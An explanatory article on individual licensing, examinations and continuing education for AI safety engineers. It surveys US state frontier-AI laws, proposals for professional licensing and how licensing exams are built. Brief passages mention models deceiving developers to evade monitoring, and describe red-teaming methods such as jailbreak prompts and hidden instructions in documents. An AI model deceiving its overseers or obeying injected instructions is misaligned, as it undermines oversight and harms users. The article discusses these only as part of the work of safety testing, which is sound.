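# Individual licensing and continuing education for AI safety engineers

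## What AI safety engineers do and what a personal license is

AI safety engineers find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI systems. Some work for governments, universities or independent testing firms. Others work for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so judge products that their own employer wants to sell. A personal license is legal permission that a person must have to do certain work. Physicians, lawyers and accountants need one in most countries. AI safety engineers do not need one in California, New York or Illinois, three US states with laws on the most advanced AI models. Whether they should need one, and whether it would do any good while the employer still pays their salary, depends on what the work involves and exactly what a license is.

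### The work

The title "AI safety engineer" does not appear in the California and Illinois laws. The nearest term is "covered employee", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), if it leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. An engineer who worked only on discriminatory outputs would probably fall outside the definition. Both states also list what a large developer's published safety framework must cover, which is a fair outline of the job.

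One of the engineer's tasks is to assess dangerous capabilities. The engineer picks a kind of harm, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and a threshold, the level of ability above which the company has committed to extra precautions. The engineer then runs tests, which may be sets of questions, practical tasks in a simulated computer network, or trials in which novices attempt a task with and without the model's help. The hard part is getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that refuses to answer or lacks the right software tools will score low even if it is dangerous, so engineers may test a version that does not refuse. They also have to judge how long to keep trying, because stopping too early can produce the same low score as testing a model that cannot do the task.

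Engineers also attack the model to find out how it fails, which is called red teaming. They write prompts meant to get it to answer requests it would normally refuse, hide instructions in documents it will read, or stage situations where it would benefit from cheating and watch what it does. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but engineers can conclude little from a failed one because a more patient or inventive attacker may succeed.

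Safety engineers also fix the problems that tests find. Their safeguards include further training, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, limits on who may use the model, and sealed-off computing environments for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Nearly all of these safeguards have some downside for the company. For example, a strict filter blocks some legitimate customers along with the dangerous ones, so the engineer who sets its sensitivity also slightly affects sales.

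After release, safety engineers monitor the system. Software scans logs of what agents have done and flags suspicious cases, and people review some of them. The engineer's interpretation of events has direct legal consequences. Under the Illinois act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), allows 15 days from discovery. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If nobody on the monitoring team recognizes an incident, the company may not know it has anything to report.

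Finally, someone has to write the argument behind the release decision, which older safety-critical industries call a safety case. Its top claim might be that releasing the model will not materially raise the risk of a biological attack. A narrower claim supports it, either that the model gives a novice little real help, or that it could help but the filters stop nearly every such request and monitoring would catch the rest in time. These claims rest on test results and on assumptions, such as that nobody steals the weights. Neither state prescribes this format, but both require a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, and to publish summaries of those assessments no later than the release.

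### The employer's hold on the work

The developer decides whether to release the model, and it also controls nearly everything the engineer needs to argue against release. It can influence the engineer through pay, particularly where part of it comes as company stock, whose value may rise with a successful launch. Access matters as much, because an engineer without the unrestricted version of the model, the logs or enough computing time cannot run a serious evaluation. A manager can withhold any of these without asking for a favorable result. A launch date fixed in advance limits how thorough the evaluation can be, and an engineer who finds something alarming usually needs the company's permission to publish it. The employer can also fire the engineer, as the Associated Press reported of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026. The two sides give different explanations for the dismissals.

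The state laws leave a large developer to define the thresholds that its own staff test against. Even a well-intentioned company therefore writes the standard, employs the people who test against it, and acts on their results.

The company does have reasons to want honest answers. A disaster would be ruinous, and California forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The legal incentive is weak, though. According to AGORA's text of the law, the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of revenue. The ban also exempts misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that relied on a hurried evaluation by its own staff might well qualify for this exemption, and the law does not hold any individual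 engineer responsible for the hurry.

California protects covered employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a danger. Publication is not one of the protected channels.

Handing the whole job to outsiders would remove the conflict, but they would have less access to information about the models. AI assurance is the business of checking whether AI systems are safe and work as intended. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for that market, reports that outside providers struggle to get information from the firms they assess, partly because those firms fear for their commercial secrets. The people who can best see how a model works are employed by its developer, and a personal license is an attempt to give them some independence while they stay there.

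### License, certification, registration, accreditation

These words are often used loosely, and the differences decide how much independence a credential can buy.

A license is a condition of doing the work at all. A surgeon without one breaks the law by operating, however good the surgery.

Certification is a voluntary statement by a private or public body that a person has met its standard. A project manager, for example, can legally work with or without the Project Management Professional certificate. AI already has such credentials. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* mentions one in AI governance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The UK government found that the quality of existing certifications in AI assurance was hard to establish, and that no organization accredited by the national accreditation service had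 issued any of them.

Registration is entry on a list of practitioners who have passed an assessment and accept a code of conduct. Britain's chartered engineers are on such a list, though most engineering work there does not require registration. In some fields, such as dentistry in Britain, the law bars unregistered people from practicing, so registration is effectively a license.

Accreditation, as used here, belongs to an organization. For example, an accrediting body examines a testing laboratory and confirms that it can do its tests competently and impartially. The laboratory's technicians are not individually accredited, so they have no accreditation to take with them if they resign.

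The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), a study of the AI assurance industry, describes professionalization as a process that usually brings training or certification and can add codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardized practices. A field can have several of these without licensing its practitioners. Licensing goes further because the state enforces it, and the medical license is the familiar model. A working licensing regime has to settle five things.

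- Coverage: which people and which work fall under the rules. Medicine covers those who treat patients and leaves out most laboratory biologists. For AI the line could take in everyone who tests models, or only the few who approve a release.
- Entry: what a candidate must show. Physicians need a degree, supervised practice and examinations.
- Reserved acts: the tasks that only license holders may perform, such as prescribing controlled drugs.
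- Renewal: how long the license lasts and what the holder must do to keep it, which often includes continuing education, meaning further learning that the holder has to complete and record.
- Discipline: who investigates complaints, and who can suspend or revoke the license.

A license affects an employer mainly through reserved acts, which only license holders may lawfully perform. If a developer could not lawfully release a model without a license holder's approval, it would need the cooperation of someone whose license it does not control. Without a reserved act, the license is only a credential that the company may value or ignore.

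### What belongs to the person and what belongs to the job

A physician who works in a hospital, for example, typically holds both a license from the state and privileges from the hospital, which are its permission to treat patients there. If the hospital cuts ties with the physician, the physician loses the privileges but keeps the license and can use it at another hospital. Only the licensing board, which issues and renews licenses and disciplines license holders, can take the license away, and a dispute with an employer is not in itself a ground for doing so.

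AI safety engineers today have something like privileges rather than a personal license. The developer grants permission to query an unreleased model, read the logs or block a launch, and can withdraw it. Covered employee status is similarly tied to a person's current duties. It is not earned by examination and does not serve as a qualification for the next job.

A dismissed engineer would keep a personal license, because the former employer would not run the body that issues it. The engineer would still lose their salary and all access to the model. The license's value would then depend on how many other employers needed license holders, and few companies build models at this level. The developer could still replace a difficult license holder with a more agreeable one.

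### Where the law stands in December 2026

The laws of California, New York and Illinois on frontier AI models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) put their duties on companies. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three laws, groups their contents under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, assess risks and report incidents, but it does not require any engineer to sign anything. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to meet these duties.

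New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), it uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's but gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state began taking registrations in November, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only developers register, and registration does not involve their engineers' names or qualifications. Illinois likewise requires a yearly disclosure statement from each large developer starting in 2027. From 2028 it also requires an annual independent audit, and the outside lead auditor must sign the report.

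The one law that comes close to a license also applies to outsiders. California's governor signed two bills in September 2026, CIO Dive reported, one on organizations that verify AI systems and the other, AB 1405, on AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an AI audit covered by the act without being on a state register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). That makes these audits a reserved act in the full sense. But the registrant can be a firm, and registration requires only filing information and paying a fee, with no examination. The act also bars auditors whose ties to the audited company, including employment, would impair their independence, so a developer's own safety staff fall well outside its scope.

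A failed New York bill, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, would also have licensed high-risk AI systems rather than safety engineers. The bill appears in the law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, which follows AI legislation in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia. None of the enacted measures on the list licenses safety engineers. The tracker is selective and covers only those five states, so it does not show that no jurisdiction has such a rule.

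In its roadmap for AI assurance, the UK government considered three routes to improvement: credentials for individuals, certification of methods, and accreditation of firms. It judged credentials for individuals the most promising in the near term, but warned that setting up a regulated industry body and professional standard straight away "may be premature", because the market is young and it is unclear what combination of skills the work requires. It planned for a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework in its first year, then work toward certification or registration. The roadmap suggests starting with auditors.

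## Who would be licensed, and the case for and against

Proposals and laws so far cover three different groups. The widest is everyone who builds commercial AI, from the staff of OpenAI to a programmer at a small medical supplier who trains a model to read scans. A far smaller group is the safety staff at developers of advanced models. The third is outside auditors, who check a developer's work for a fee. Auditors may be the easiest group to start with, but most calls for licensing have focused on other groups.

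A license written for one group can miss the problems of another, because the groups fail in different ways. A builder may be careless or badly trained. A safety engineer at a developer may be excellent at the job and still be unable to get the company to act on an unwelcome result. An auditor can speak more freely but sees less of the model and wants repeat business from the client. Safety engineers at developers have received the least attention, because the most detailed proposal concerns builders and the recent state laws concern auditors.

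### A license for everyone who builds commercial AI

Chinmayi Sharma, an associate professor at Fordham Law School, makes the detailed proposal in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, a Washington University Law Review article. She traces harmful AI to engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. She opens with the hundreds of tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict how they would fare. One review she cites covered 731 such systems and found that only five had performed adequately in reliable studies. Another found that none of 62 was fit for clinical use, though some hospitals were using such tools.

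Her remedy is modeled on medical licensing. States license most American professions, but she would have Congress create a federal board because AI products cross state lines so easily. Members of the public would sit on the board alongside engineers. She suggests that practicing engineers hold no more than half the seats, to keep the profession from running the board for its own benefit.

The board would first decide what counts as AI engineering, since Sharma thinks a statutory definition would be too rigid. Training a model certainly counts. She would let the board decide whether compiling the training data or testing the model also count, and whether to create several grades of license.

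Under Sharma's proposal, nobody could build commercial AI without a license. Candidates would need some standardized training and would have to show competence. Sharma also wants AI degrees to include compulsory courses on safety, security and ethics, which very few now do. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), a shorter version of the argument, leaves the board to decide details such as whether to require an examination, a particular degree or years of experience.

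License holders would have to follow technical and ethical practice standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing the literature, testing drafts in the field and taking public comments. She calls the existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison.

Enforcement would fall largely to the profession. The board would investigate complaints from colleagues or the public and hold hearings where necessary. It could fine engineers or suspend or revoke their licenses. Sharma admits that medical boards are short of money and often too lenient, so she wants the government to fund this one well, open its proceedings to the public, and perhaps give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. Engineers could also face malpractice suits, in which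 courts would judge them by customary care, the accepted practice of the profession.

For safety engineers, the effect on employers matters most. If a manager orders a practice that the profession's standards forbid, the engineer can refuse by citing a rule that the company did not write and cannot waive. A company that insists risks a lawsuit. Sharma also expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give them another reason not to insist. In her example, if the profession banned the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not force its engineers to break the ban. An engineer who resigned over such an order would keep the license and could take it to a competitor or start a company.

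A license helps a safety engineer refuse an order to cut corners only if the standard is specific enough to forbid the order and the company cannot find another license holder who reads the standard differently. The same conditions apply to surgeons, but surgery has older and more detailed standards, and surgeons have many more hospitals to choose from than frontier safety engineers have developers.

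A license this broad would also keep people out of the field. Sharma accepts that many licensing rules are hard to defend. US cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She replies that even licensing's harshest critics accept it for some services whose quality customers cannot judge. This describes a hospital buying a diagnostic tool fairly well, but it fits a safety engineer's employer less well, because a developer can usually tell good testing from bad and may just want less of it. Sharma's 2023 article has an argument that fits safety engineers better. A city commissions a bridge, but its citizens suffer if it collapses. An AI developer likewise bears only part of the harm from a failure, so it has too little reason to pay for caution.

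In *Licensing AI Engineers*, a short blog post about Sharma's article, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) saw the appeal of the idea but doubted that it was feasible. He did not elaborate. One practical difficulty is that anyone with a computer can adapt a small model and sell the result, so the board would have to find and police a vast number of people before it reached the few hundred or few thousand whose mistakes could be catastrophic.

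### What the research exception would do to safety staff

Sharma would exempt engineers in research labs and open-source communities from licensing. She argues that licenses are for people who offer the public a product or service, and that a physician who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practicing medicine.

An exception for research makes sense at a university, but at an AI developer it would mean that some members of the safety team needed licenses and others didn't. An engineer who tunes the filter on a released chatbot is working on a commercial product, while a colleague who studies how small experimental models learn to deceive is doing research by almost any definition. Someone who tests whether an unreleased model can help with biological weapons could fall into either group, because the model is not yet a product but the results will help decide whether it becomes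 one. If the board ruled that testing is not AI engineering, this person would need no license even without the research exception.

Exempt staff would avoid the fees and examinations, but they would lose a professional standard to cite against a manager and a credential they would keep if dismissed. The developer would have a reason to call its evaluators researchers, since it could then staff the team without regard to the licensing board.

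Some dangers also arise before any release, when a company's own staff use a new model. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the Illinois act, lists risks from internal use among the things a large developer's safety framework must address. Yet Sharma's rule would seem to treat work on a model that no customer uses as research.

Medicine provides a better way to draw the line. A pathologist who examines a biopsy may never meet the patient but needs a license because a surgeon will act on the report, while a biologist who studies the same kind of cells for a journal article does not need one. For AI, the license could cover any evaluation that a company relies on when it releases a model or puts it to internal use, whatever the team is called. Exploratory work would stay exempt. In awkward cases, such as when a research finding is used months later in a safety case, the board would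 have to decide who is responsible for it.

### What the professional societies want

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents professional engineers (PEs), who hold licenses from US states and territories. It says in its position statement that people who "design, develop, deploy, or oversee" AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would leave out a programmer who builds a film recommender, whom Sharma's proposal would cover. But it is wider than Sharma's proposal in another way, because it has no exception for research and the word "oversee" could easily include safety staff.

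"Direct impact" is harder to define. Software that controls a water treatment plant clearly has one. A general-purpose chatbot can endanger the public if it helps a user make a weapon, but its developer could argue that the impact is indirect because the user does the harm. NSPE's statement does not settle this question, which determines whether most of the work at frontier developers would require a license.

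An earlier NSPE proposal was more specific. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on a framework for managing AI risk, the society's president, Rick Guerra, recommended putting a licensed engineer or "duly certified" individual in charge of decisions about protecting the public. That person could approve or reject the process, methodology or other features of an AI project. Guerra's proposal would require far fewer people to hold credentials than licensing the whole team would, and comes closest to describing a safety engineer with real power over a project. But it accepts certification instead of a license, so the person might not have a license that a state could revoke.

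NSPE's members would gain if more work required the license they already hold. This does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to check carefully whether the PE license tests anything relevant to AI.

BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, recommends requiring professional registration and adherence to a code of conduct for every technology job in the public sector, including jobs with contractors. It also wants a public register for high-impact roles, such as those involving automated decisions or especially sensitive personal data. Registered professionals would work toward published goals for continuing education. The public sector rule would not cover a safety engineer at a private developer with no government contracts.

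BCS supports its case with a YouGov survey of a nationally representative sample of more than 2,000 UK adults. BCS reports that 85 percent thought IT staff whose systems affect the public "should be required to join a public register" and should be bound, "like doctors or lawyers", by an independent code. Eighty-two percent thought people in high-impact AI roles should be professionally registered and meet independent standards of competence and ethics. Three quarters said they would trust an IT professional more if that person were on a public register and accountable to a code. The Engineering Council, which regulates Britain's engineering profession, repeated the figures in October 2025 in *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report*.

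The sample is large enough, but the wording encourages agreement. It compares IT staff with two respected professions and mentions no drawbacks, such as higher prices or fewer people able to do the work. Few people would object to competence and ethics. Support was much lower on the question of who should be in charge, with only 50 percent saying an independent body "such as BCS" should uphold the standards. The survey is decent evidence that the British public likes the idea of accountable technologists, but it does not show that people would back a legal ban on unregistered ones.

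### Auditors in state law

State legislators have focused on outside auditors and have mostly written rules for organizations. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, creates a voluntary state designation for "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire an auditor that has the designation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must consider whether an applicant employs or engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise". The statute does not define "sufficient" or mention a degree, an exam or a minimum amount of experience, but the agency could add such requirements when it writes the detailed criteria.

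The companion law, AB 1405, establishes the mandatory register of auditors. In the text published by CalMatters, it requires the people assigned to an audit to "collectively" have the necessary knowledge and skills. This is reasonable because an audit may need a biologist and a security expert as well as a machine learning engineer, but it also means that no individual auditor earns a credential to take to the next employer.

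Accountants are the exception. If they hold a California accountancy license and follow their profession's standards, the act treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence. When the agency finds that an accountant has violated the act, it notifies the state's accountancy board, which investigates under its usual procedures. Accountants' own code already requires them to be competent for the work they take on. Still, theirs is the only personal license that carries any weight in California's AI audit law, and their profession developed around financial statements.

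SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to set its criteria, but an executive order of September 18 moved the deadline up to May 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The summary gives two dates for opening the auditor register, May 1 and December 1, 2027, both earlier than the statutory deadline of January 2029. The order also required the agency to report by November 16, 2026 on whether verification organizations could work onsite at frontier developers. If California allows onsite work, some outsiders would gain access that only employees have now, and the choice between licensing insiders and licensing auditors would matter less.

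The Illinois governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement follows a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that late amendments clarified the qualifications of third-party auditors. The amendments do not seem to amount to a license, since Mondaq describes California, which acted two months later, as the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. A lead auditor in Illinois therefore does not risk losing a state license for signing a bad report, even though the report is very important to the developer.

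Virginia initially went furthest. A bill by Delegate Cliff Hayes would have let verification organizations apply for a license from the state's information technology agency, according to the summary in VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Legislators amended the bill to require only a study, and it became law in April. The act, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required a joint legislative commission to examine whether a framework for such organizations was feasible, and to consider licensing them only if it recommended a framework. The matters to study include risk metrics, existing standards and cost, but not the qualifications of individual assessors.

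The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026. In October, Hayes promised AI regulation in the 2027 session and said it would likely cover chatbots, children's online safety and privacy, according to Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026). He did not list verification organizations, and Virginia has no license for them as of December 2026. A draft bill in Congress would create a federal license, but also for organizations rather than individuals, as Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026) recorded in June.

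### Are there standards to license against?

The main objection to licensing AI engineers is that there are no agreed standards for good work in the field. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar, earlier raised the possibility of treating ordinary software developers as professionals in malpractice cases. According to Sharma, he is skeptical about doing the same for AI engineers because their field is young and lacks such standards.

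Licensing requires agreed standards. Examiners need them to write the test, and the disciplinary board needs them to decide whether an engineer who stopped testing after two days was negligent or unlucky. An engineer who refuses an order needs them to justify the refusal. If experts disagree about how much testing is enough, the engineer has only a personal opinion to set against the manager's.

TechNet, an industry group, made the same complaint in Illinois, telling legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, CBS News reported. The bill's House sponsor replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits. That reply addresses whether there are enough auditors, but not how two capable firms would reach the same verdict on the same model. California's legislators effectively conceded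 part of TechNet's point in AB 1405, which requires auditors to follow recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

Sharma replies that the field's youth and disagreements are reasons to professionalize, since a licensing board would force the field to pool what it knows. She adds that older professions also work with much uncertainty; physicians prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. And she argues that a standard can begin by ruling out only the worst practice. In 2023 she pointed out that people were building models without a basic grasp of the statistics involved, and that researchers already had methods for red teaming and for measuring bias.

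The argument for a minimum standard is convincing, and AB 1405 offers an example for safety work. It requires an auditor's report to state the audit's scope, results and limits, including any important gaps in the evidence or access. Auditors can comply without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. A licensing board could apply similar rules to employees now. For example, it could discipline an engineer who reported that a model was harmless without disclosing that the only version tested had been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

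But the hardest disputes at a developer are usually about questions that a minimum standard doesn't cover, such as whether a team should spend another month trying to draw out a dangerous ability, or whether a filter that stops 99 percent of harmful requests is good enough. A rule about honest reporting would not settle either question, so an engineer who wanted to delay a launch over one of them would have little to cite. Choi's objection is therefore weak against licensing as a guarantee of basic competence and honesty, but much stronger against Sharma's hope that a license would let engineers overrule their employers.

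Her history of the professions also weakens the idea that licensing can make a field mature. Most professions, she writes, began with university programs that taught similar material, then formed associations with voluntary codes, and finally won mandatory licensing. AI engineering has begun the first stage. The UK government's roadmap for auditors follows roughly the same order.

Professional standards can also take too long to write. If AI engineers had started a manual when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and it took six years as the psychiatrists' did, they would still have about two years to go. Sharma argues that experts can revise their rules faster than legislators can, and she is probably right. Staff of a Virginia legislative research agency warned that the office that drafts the state's bills has limited expertise in technology law, Radio IQ reported. A board could publish short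 rules and amend them every few months. But its practicing engineers would still tend to come from the few companies the rules would restrain, because those companies have most of the relevant experience.

### Licensing persons, companies or models

A government could instead license the company, which would then need permission to train or sell advanced models. Or it could examine and license each model before release. Sharma prefers licensing individuals for three main reasons, but each is weaker for frontier safety work than for commercial AI in general.

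One reason is competition. Company permits are expensive, which favors large firms, and she expects talented people to gather at the companies that have them. A licensed engineer could leave and use the credential to attract investors. This is plausible for a medical software firm but much less so for a frontier developer, since a license does not provide the computing power needed to train a model. Legislators can also exempt small firms by setting a threshold, as the three states with frontier laws have done. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) estimates that the Illinois act now covers only a handful of developers.

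Sharma argues that inspecting a finished product comes too late, because AI systems are hard to examine and their faults are hard to undo. Engineers make choices about data and design from the first day, and she is right that a regulator will never see most of them. For the most dangerous abilities, however, the most important decision may be whether to release the model. Withholding it can still prevent much of the harm, even if nobody can repair it.

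She also argues that professionals can resist their managers. Critics have told her that AI development starts with the board of directors and the executives, who set the budget and the deadline. She answers that a hospital's board also sets budgets, but cannot impose a cut that would force its physicians to commit malpractice. The comparison holds only where a standard specifies how much care is enough, and frontier AI does not yet have one.

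Licensing companies puts the penalty on the party that makes the decision and collects the revenue. As a condition of the license, a regulator could require a minimum testing budget or guaranteed access to the unrestricted model, which an individual engineer cannot provide. However, the regulator sees mainly what the company chooses to show. Licensing models is more direct still, but it makes the lack of standards a bigger problem because an official has to decide whether a model is safe enough, rather than only whether an engineer is competent.

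A government could combine the approaches by licensing the company on condition that a personally licensed engineer, with guaranteed access to the evidence, approves each release. Guerra's credentialed individual would need such a rule, because otherwise the developer could create the post and still release the model over that person's objections.

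## How competence is defined and examined

Giving a licensed engineer the final say over a release would help little if the license weren't evidence of the engineer's ability. Most licensing boards judge ability by an examination, along with a degree and some years of practice. The people who write these examinations begin by asking practitioners what their work involves, rather than by deciding for themselves what a good practitioner should know.

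ISC2, a nonprofit that certifies cybersecurity professionals, is developing a certificate in AI security. It announced the project in July 2026, scheduled a pilot exam for December and hopes to launch the certificate in early 2027. The project shows how an examining body develops a test for a young field, although the certificate will be voluntary and ISC2 did not design it for the safety staff of frontier developers.

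### Surveying the work

The first step is a job task analysis, a survey of the tasks people in an occupation perform and the knowledge they need. For PE licenses in the United States, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes the exams and state boards grant the licenses. NCEES asks working engineers to rate how relevant various tasks, skills and areas of knowledge are to their jobs. According to *The Ultimate Test* (Boykin, 2016), it wants at least 200 replies because a smaller sample may produce an exam that doesn't match the industry. A committee then picks out the top-rated items with the help of a psychometric consultant, a specialist in measuring ability. The committee also checks whether the answers differ by region or years of experience.

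ISC2 had a much larger sample, with about 10,000 volunteers contributing through its surveys (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Its exam has six domains. The first three are basic concepts of AI and security; governance, which includes ethics, risk and compliance; and data, privacy and the security of the model itself. The other three are secure architecture, including access control; daily operations and incident response; and threats, testing and the system's life cycle.

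Next, the examiners decide how much of the exam each topic gets. When ISC2 (2026) revised its entry-level cybersecurity exam, it cut the weight of security principles from 26 to 24 percent and created a separate governance domain worth 17.3 percent.

The results depend heavily on who answers the survey. Most of ISC2's volunteers presumably protect organizations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, and few have probably tested an unreleased frontier model. A survey of frontier safety staff would produce a different list of topics. Getting 200 replies from them should be possible, but many would come from the same few companies.

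A survey can also undervalue rare tasks. An engineer may review filter logs every day but decide only twice a year whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If examiners weight topics by how often the task comes up, the exam will barely cover the second task. And a survey records what people do now, which may not be good enough. If launch dates force most evaluators to stop testing early, the survey will record early stopping as normal practice.

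Exams also go out of date. NCEES reviews each PE exam every six to eight years, and each review takes 12 to 18 months. ISC2 reviews its exams every three years, and its chief operating officer, Casey Marks, promised to update the AI exam between reviews as well, according to Network World's *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification*. Even three years is a long time in this field. An exam written in December 2023 would have included little about agents that work for hours on their own.

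### Writing and piloting the questions

Practitioners also write the questions. More than 800 volunteers sat on NCEES exam committees in 2018, according to *The PE Exam* (Kaplan-Leiserson, 2018). For the larger exams, they build a bank of questions from which a computer assembles a different but equivalent test for each candidate.

Small engineering fields also have their own licensing exams. Some PE exams attract no more than a couple of hundred candidates a year, who all take the same test on the same day. Technical societies help NCEES write several of these. The American Nuclear Society's committee spent four years preparing its exam to be taken on computers, and six volunteers assembled a 643-page reference handbook for it. AI safety is therefore probably a large enough field to have its own exam, though its experts would have to volunteer a lot of their spare time.

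Candidates wrote out their solutions on the first national PE exams. Volunteers graded them by hand with a shared scoring guide, but Tim Miller, the director of exams at NCEES, told Kaplan-Leiserson that getting ten people to grade alike was "difficult at best". The council moved entirely to multiple choice in the early 2000s. Machine grading is faster and more consistent, but it is harder to use for work such as a safety case, whose quality depends on a long argument.

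Examiners pilot each question to see how many candidates get it right, and whether those who do well on the whole exam get it right more often than those who do badly. If strong candidates miss a question as often as weak ones, the question is probably ambiguous or its official answer is wrong.

ISC2 sought 3,000 volunteers for its December pilot. Marks said the results would help show whether the exam measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The certificate still had no name in October. ISC2's chief executive expects to offer the certificate in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps as early as January, if the pilot goes well.

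This kind of pilot can get rid of bad questions, but it can't show that people who pass will do the job better than people who fail. To show that, ISC2 would have to follow both groups at work, and serious AI security failures may be too rare for the comparison to reveal much.

### Setting the pass mark

In the Angoff method, which is common in medical education, a panel of experts sets an exam's pass mark, or cut score. The experts imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate how likely that person is to answer each question correctly. *Angoff anchor statements* describes how the average of their estimates becomes the cut score.

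Suppose three judges rate a five-question exam. Each number in the table is a judge's estimate of how many out of 100 borderline candidates would answer the question correctly.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |

The averages add up to 325. Dividing by 100 gives 3.25, the number of questions a borderline candidate should get right, so the pass mark is 3.25 out of 5, or 65 percent. On a real 100-question exam with the same average, a candidate would need 65 correct answers.

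Many panels then discuss their ratings and rate the questions again. If Judge C decided question 4 was easier than it first looked and raised the estimate from 30 to 45, the question's average would rise to 45 and the pass mark to 66 percent. The pass mark also depends on how hard the questions are. If the examiners replaced question 4 with one that 70 of 100 borderline candidates would get right, the original pass mark would rise from 65 to 71 percent. NCEES likewise requires a higher score on an easier version of a PE exam, so that nobody gains an advantage from when they take it.

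The calculation is simple, but it relies on guesses. Judge A alone would have set the mark at 68 percent and Judge B at 62. Someone who scored 64 would pass or fail depending on which judge the examiners had invited.

An expert panel's pass mark can differ widely from the established one. Yim and Shin (2020), in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, asked 16 nursing professors to set pass marks for two mock versions of Korea's nursing license exam. The professors arrived at 74.4 and 76.8, compared with the traditional 60 percent. A candidate who scored 70 percent would have passed under the traditional mark but failed under either of the new ones.

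Discussion among judges doesn't necessarily change the pass mark much. *Similarity of the cut score in test sets with different item amounts* reports two rounds of ratings for three years of Korea's medical license exam. The largest change was for the 2018 exam, from 62.8 to 62.0 percent. This suggests that the judges were consistent, but they could consistently misjudge what a borderline candidate can do. According to *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination*, nobody can really estimate the probability that such a candidate will answer a given question correctly. It treats the pass mark as a policy decision, which seems right.

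In AI safety, the choice of judges who set the pass mark would matter a great deal. Judges employed by developers might prefer a low mark, because their companies would need enough license holders to approve releases. Judges who already held the license would benefit from a high mark, which would keep competitors out. A board could combine both groups with academics and government evaluators, and publish the range of the judges' ratings along with the average.

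### Degrees and years of practice

Exams are only part of the PE route. An engineer usually earns an accredited degree, passes a first exam in engineering fundamentals, works for four years (typically under a licensed engineer), and passes a second exam in a specialty such as power or nuclear engineering. NCEES also offered a software engineering exam but later discontinued it.

The order is less strict than it used to be. In 2014 NCEES dropped four years of experience from its recommended requirements for taking the second exam, and Boykin listed nine states that no longer required that experience before the exam. Candidates in those states can take the exam early, but they still need the four years before they get the license.

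First-time examinees with four or five years of experience had the highest pass rate. This is some evidence that experience teaches what the exam tests, although candidates choose when to take it, and well-prepared candidates may choose differently from the rest. Wendy Lick, who chaired the mechanical engineering exam committee, told Boykin that she had thought the exam was just an extra hurdle until she saw people with the required degree and experience miss questions they should have gotten right. This is only one volunteer's impression, but it is a good reason not to rely on years of experience alone.

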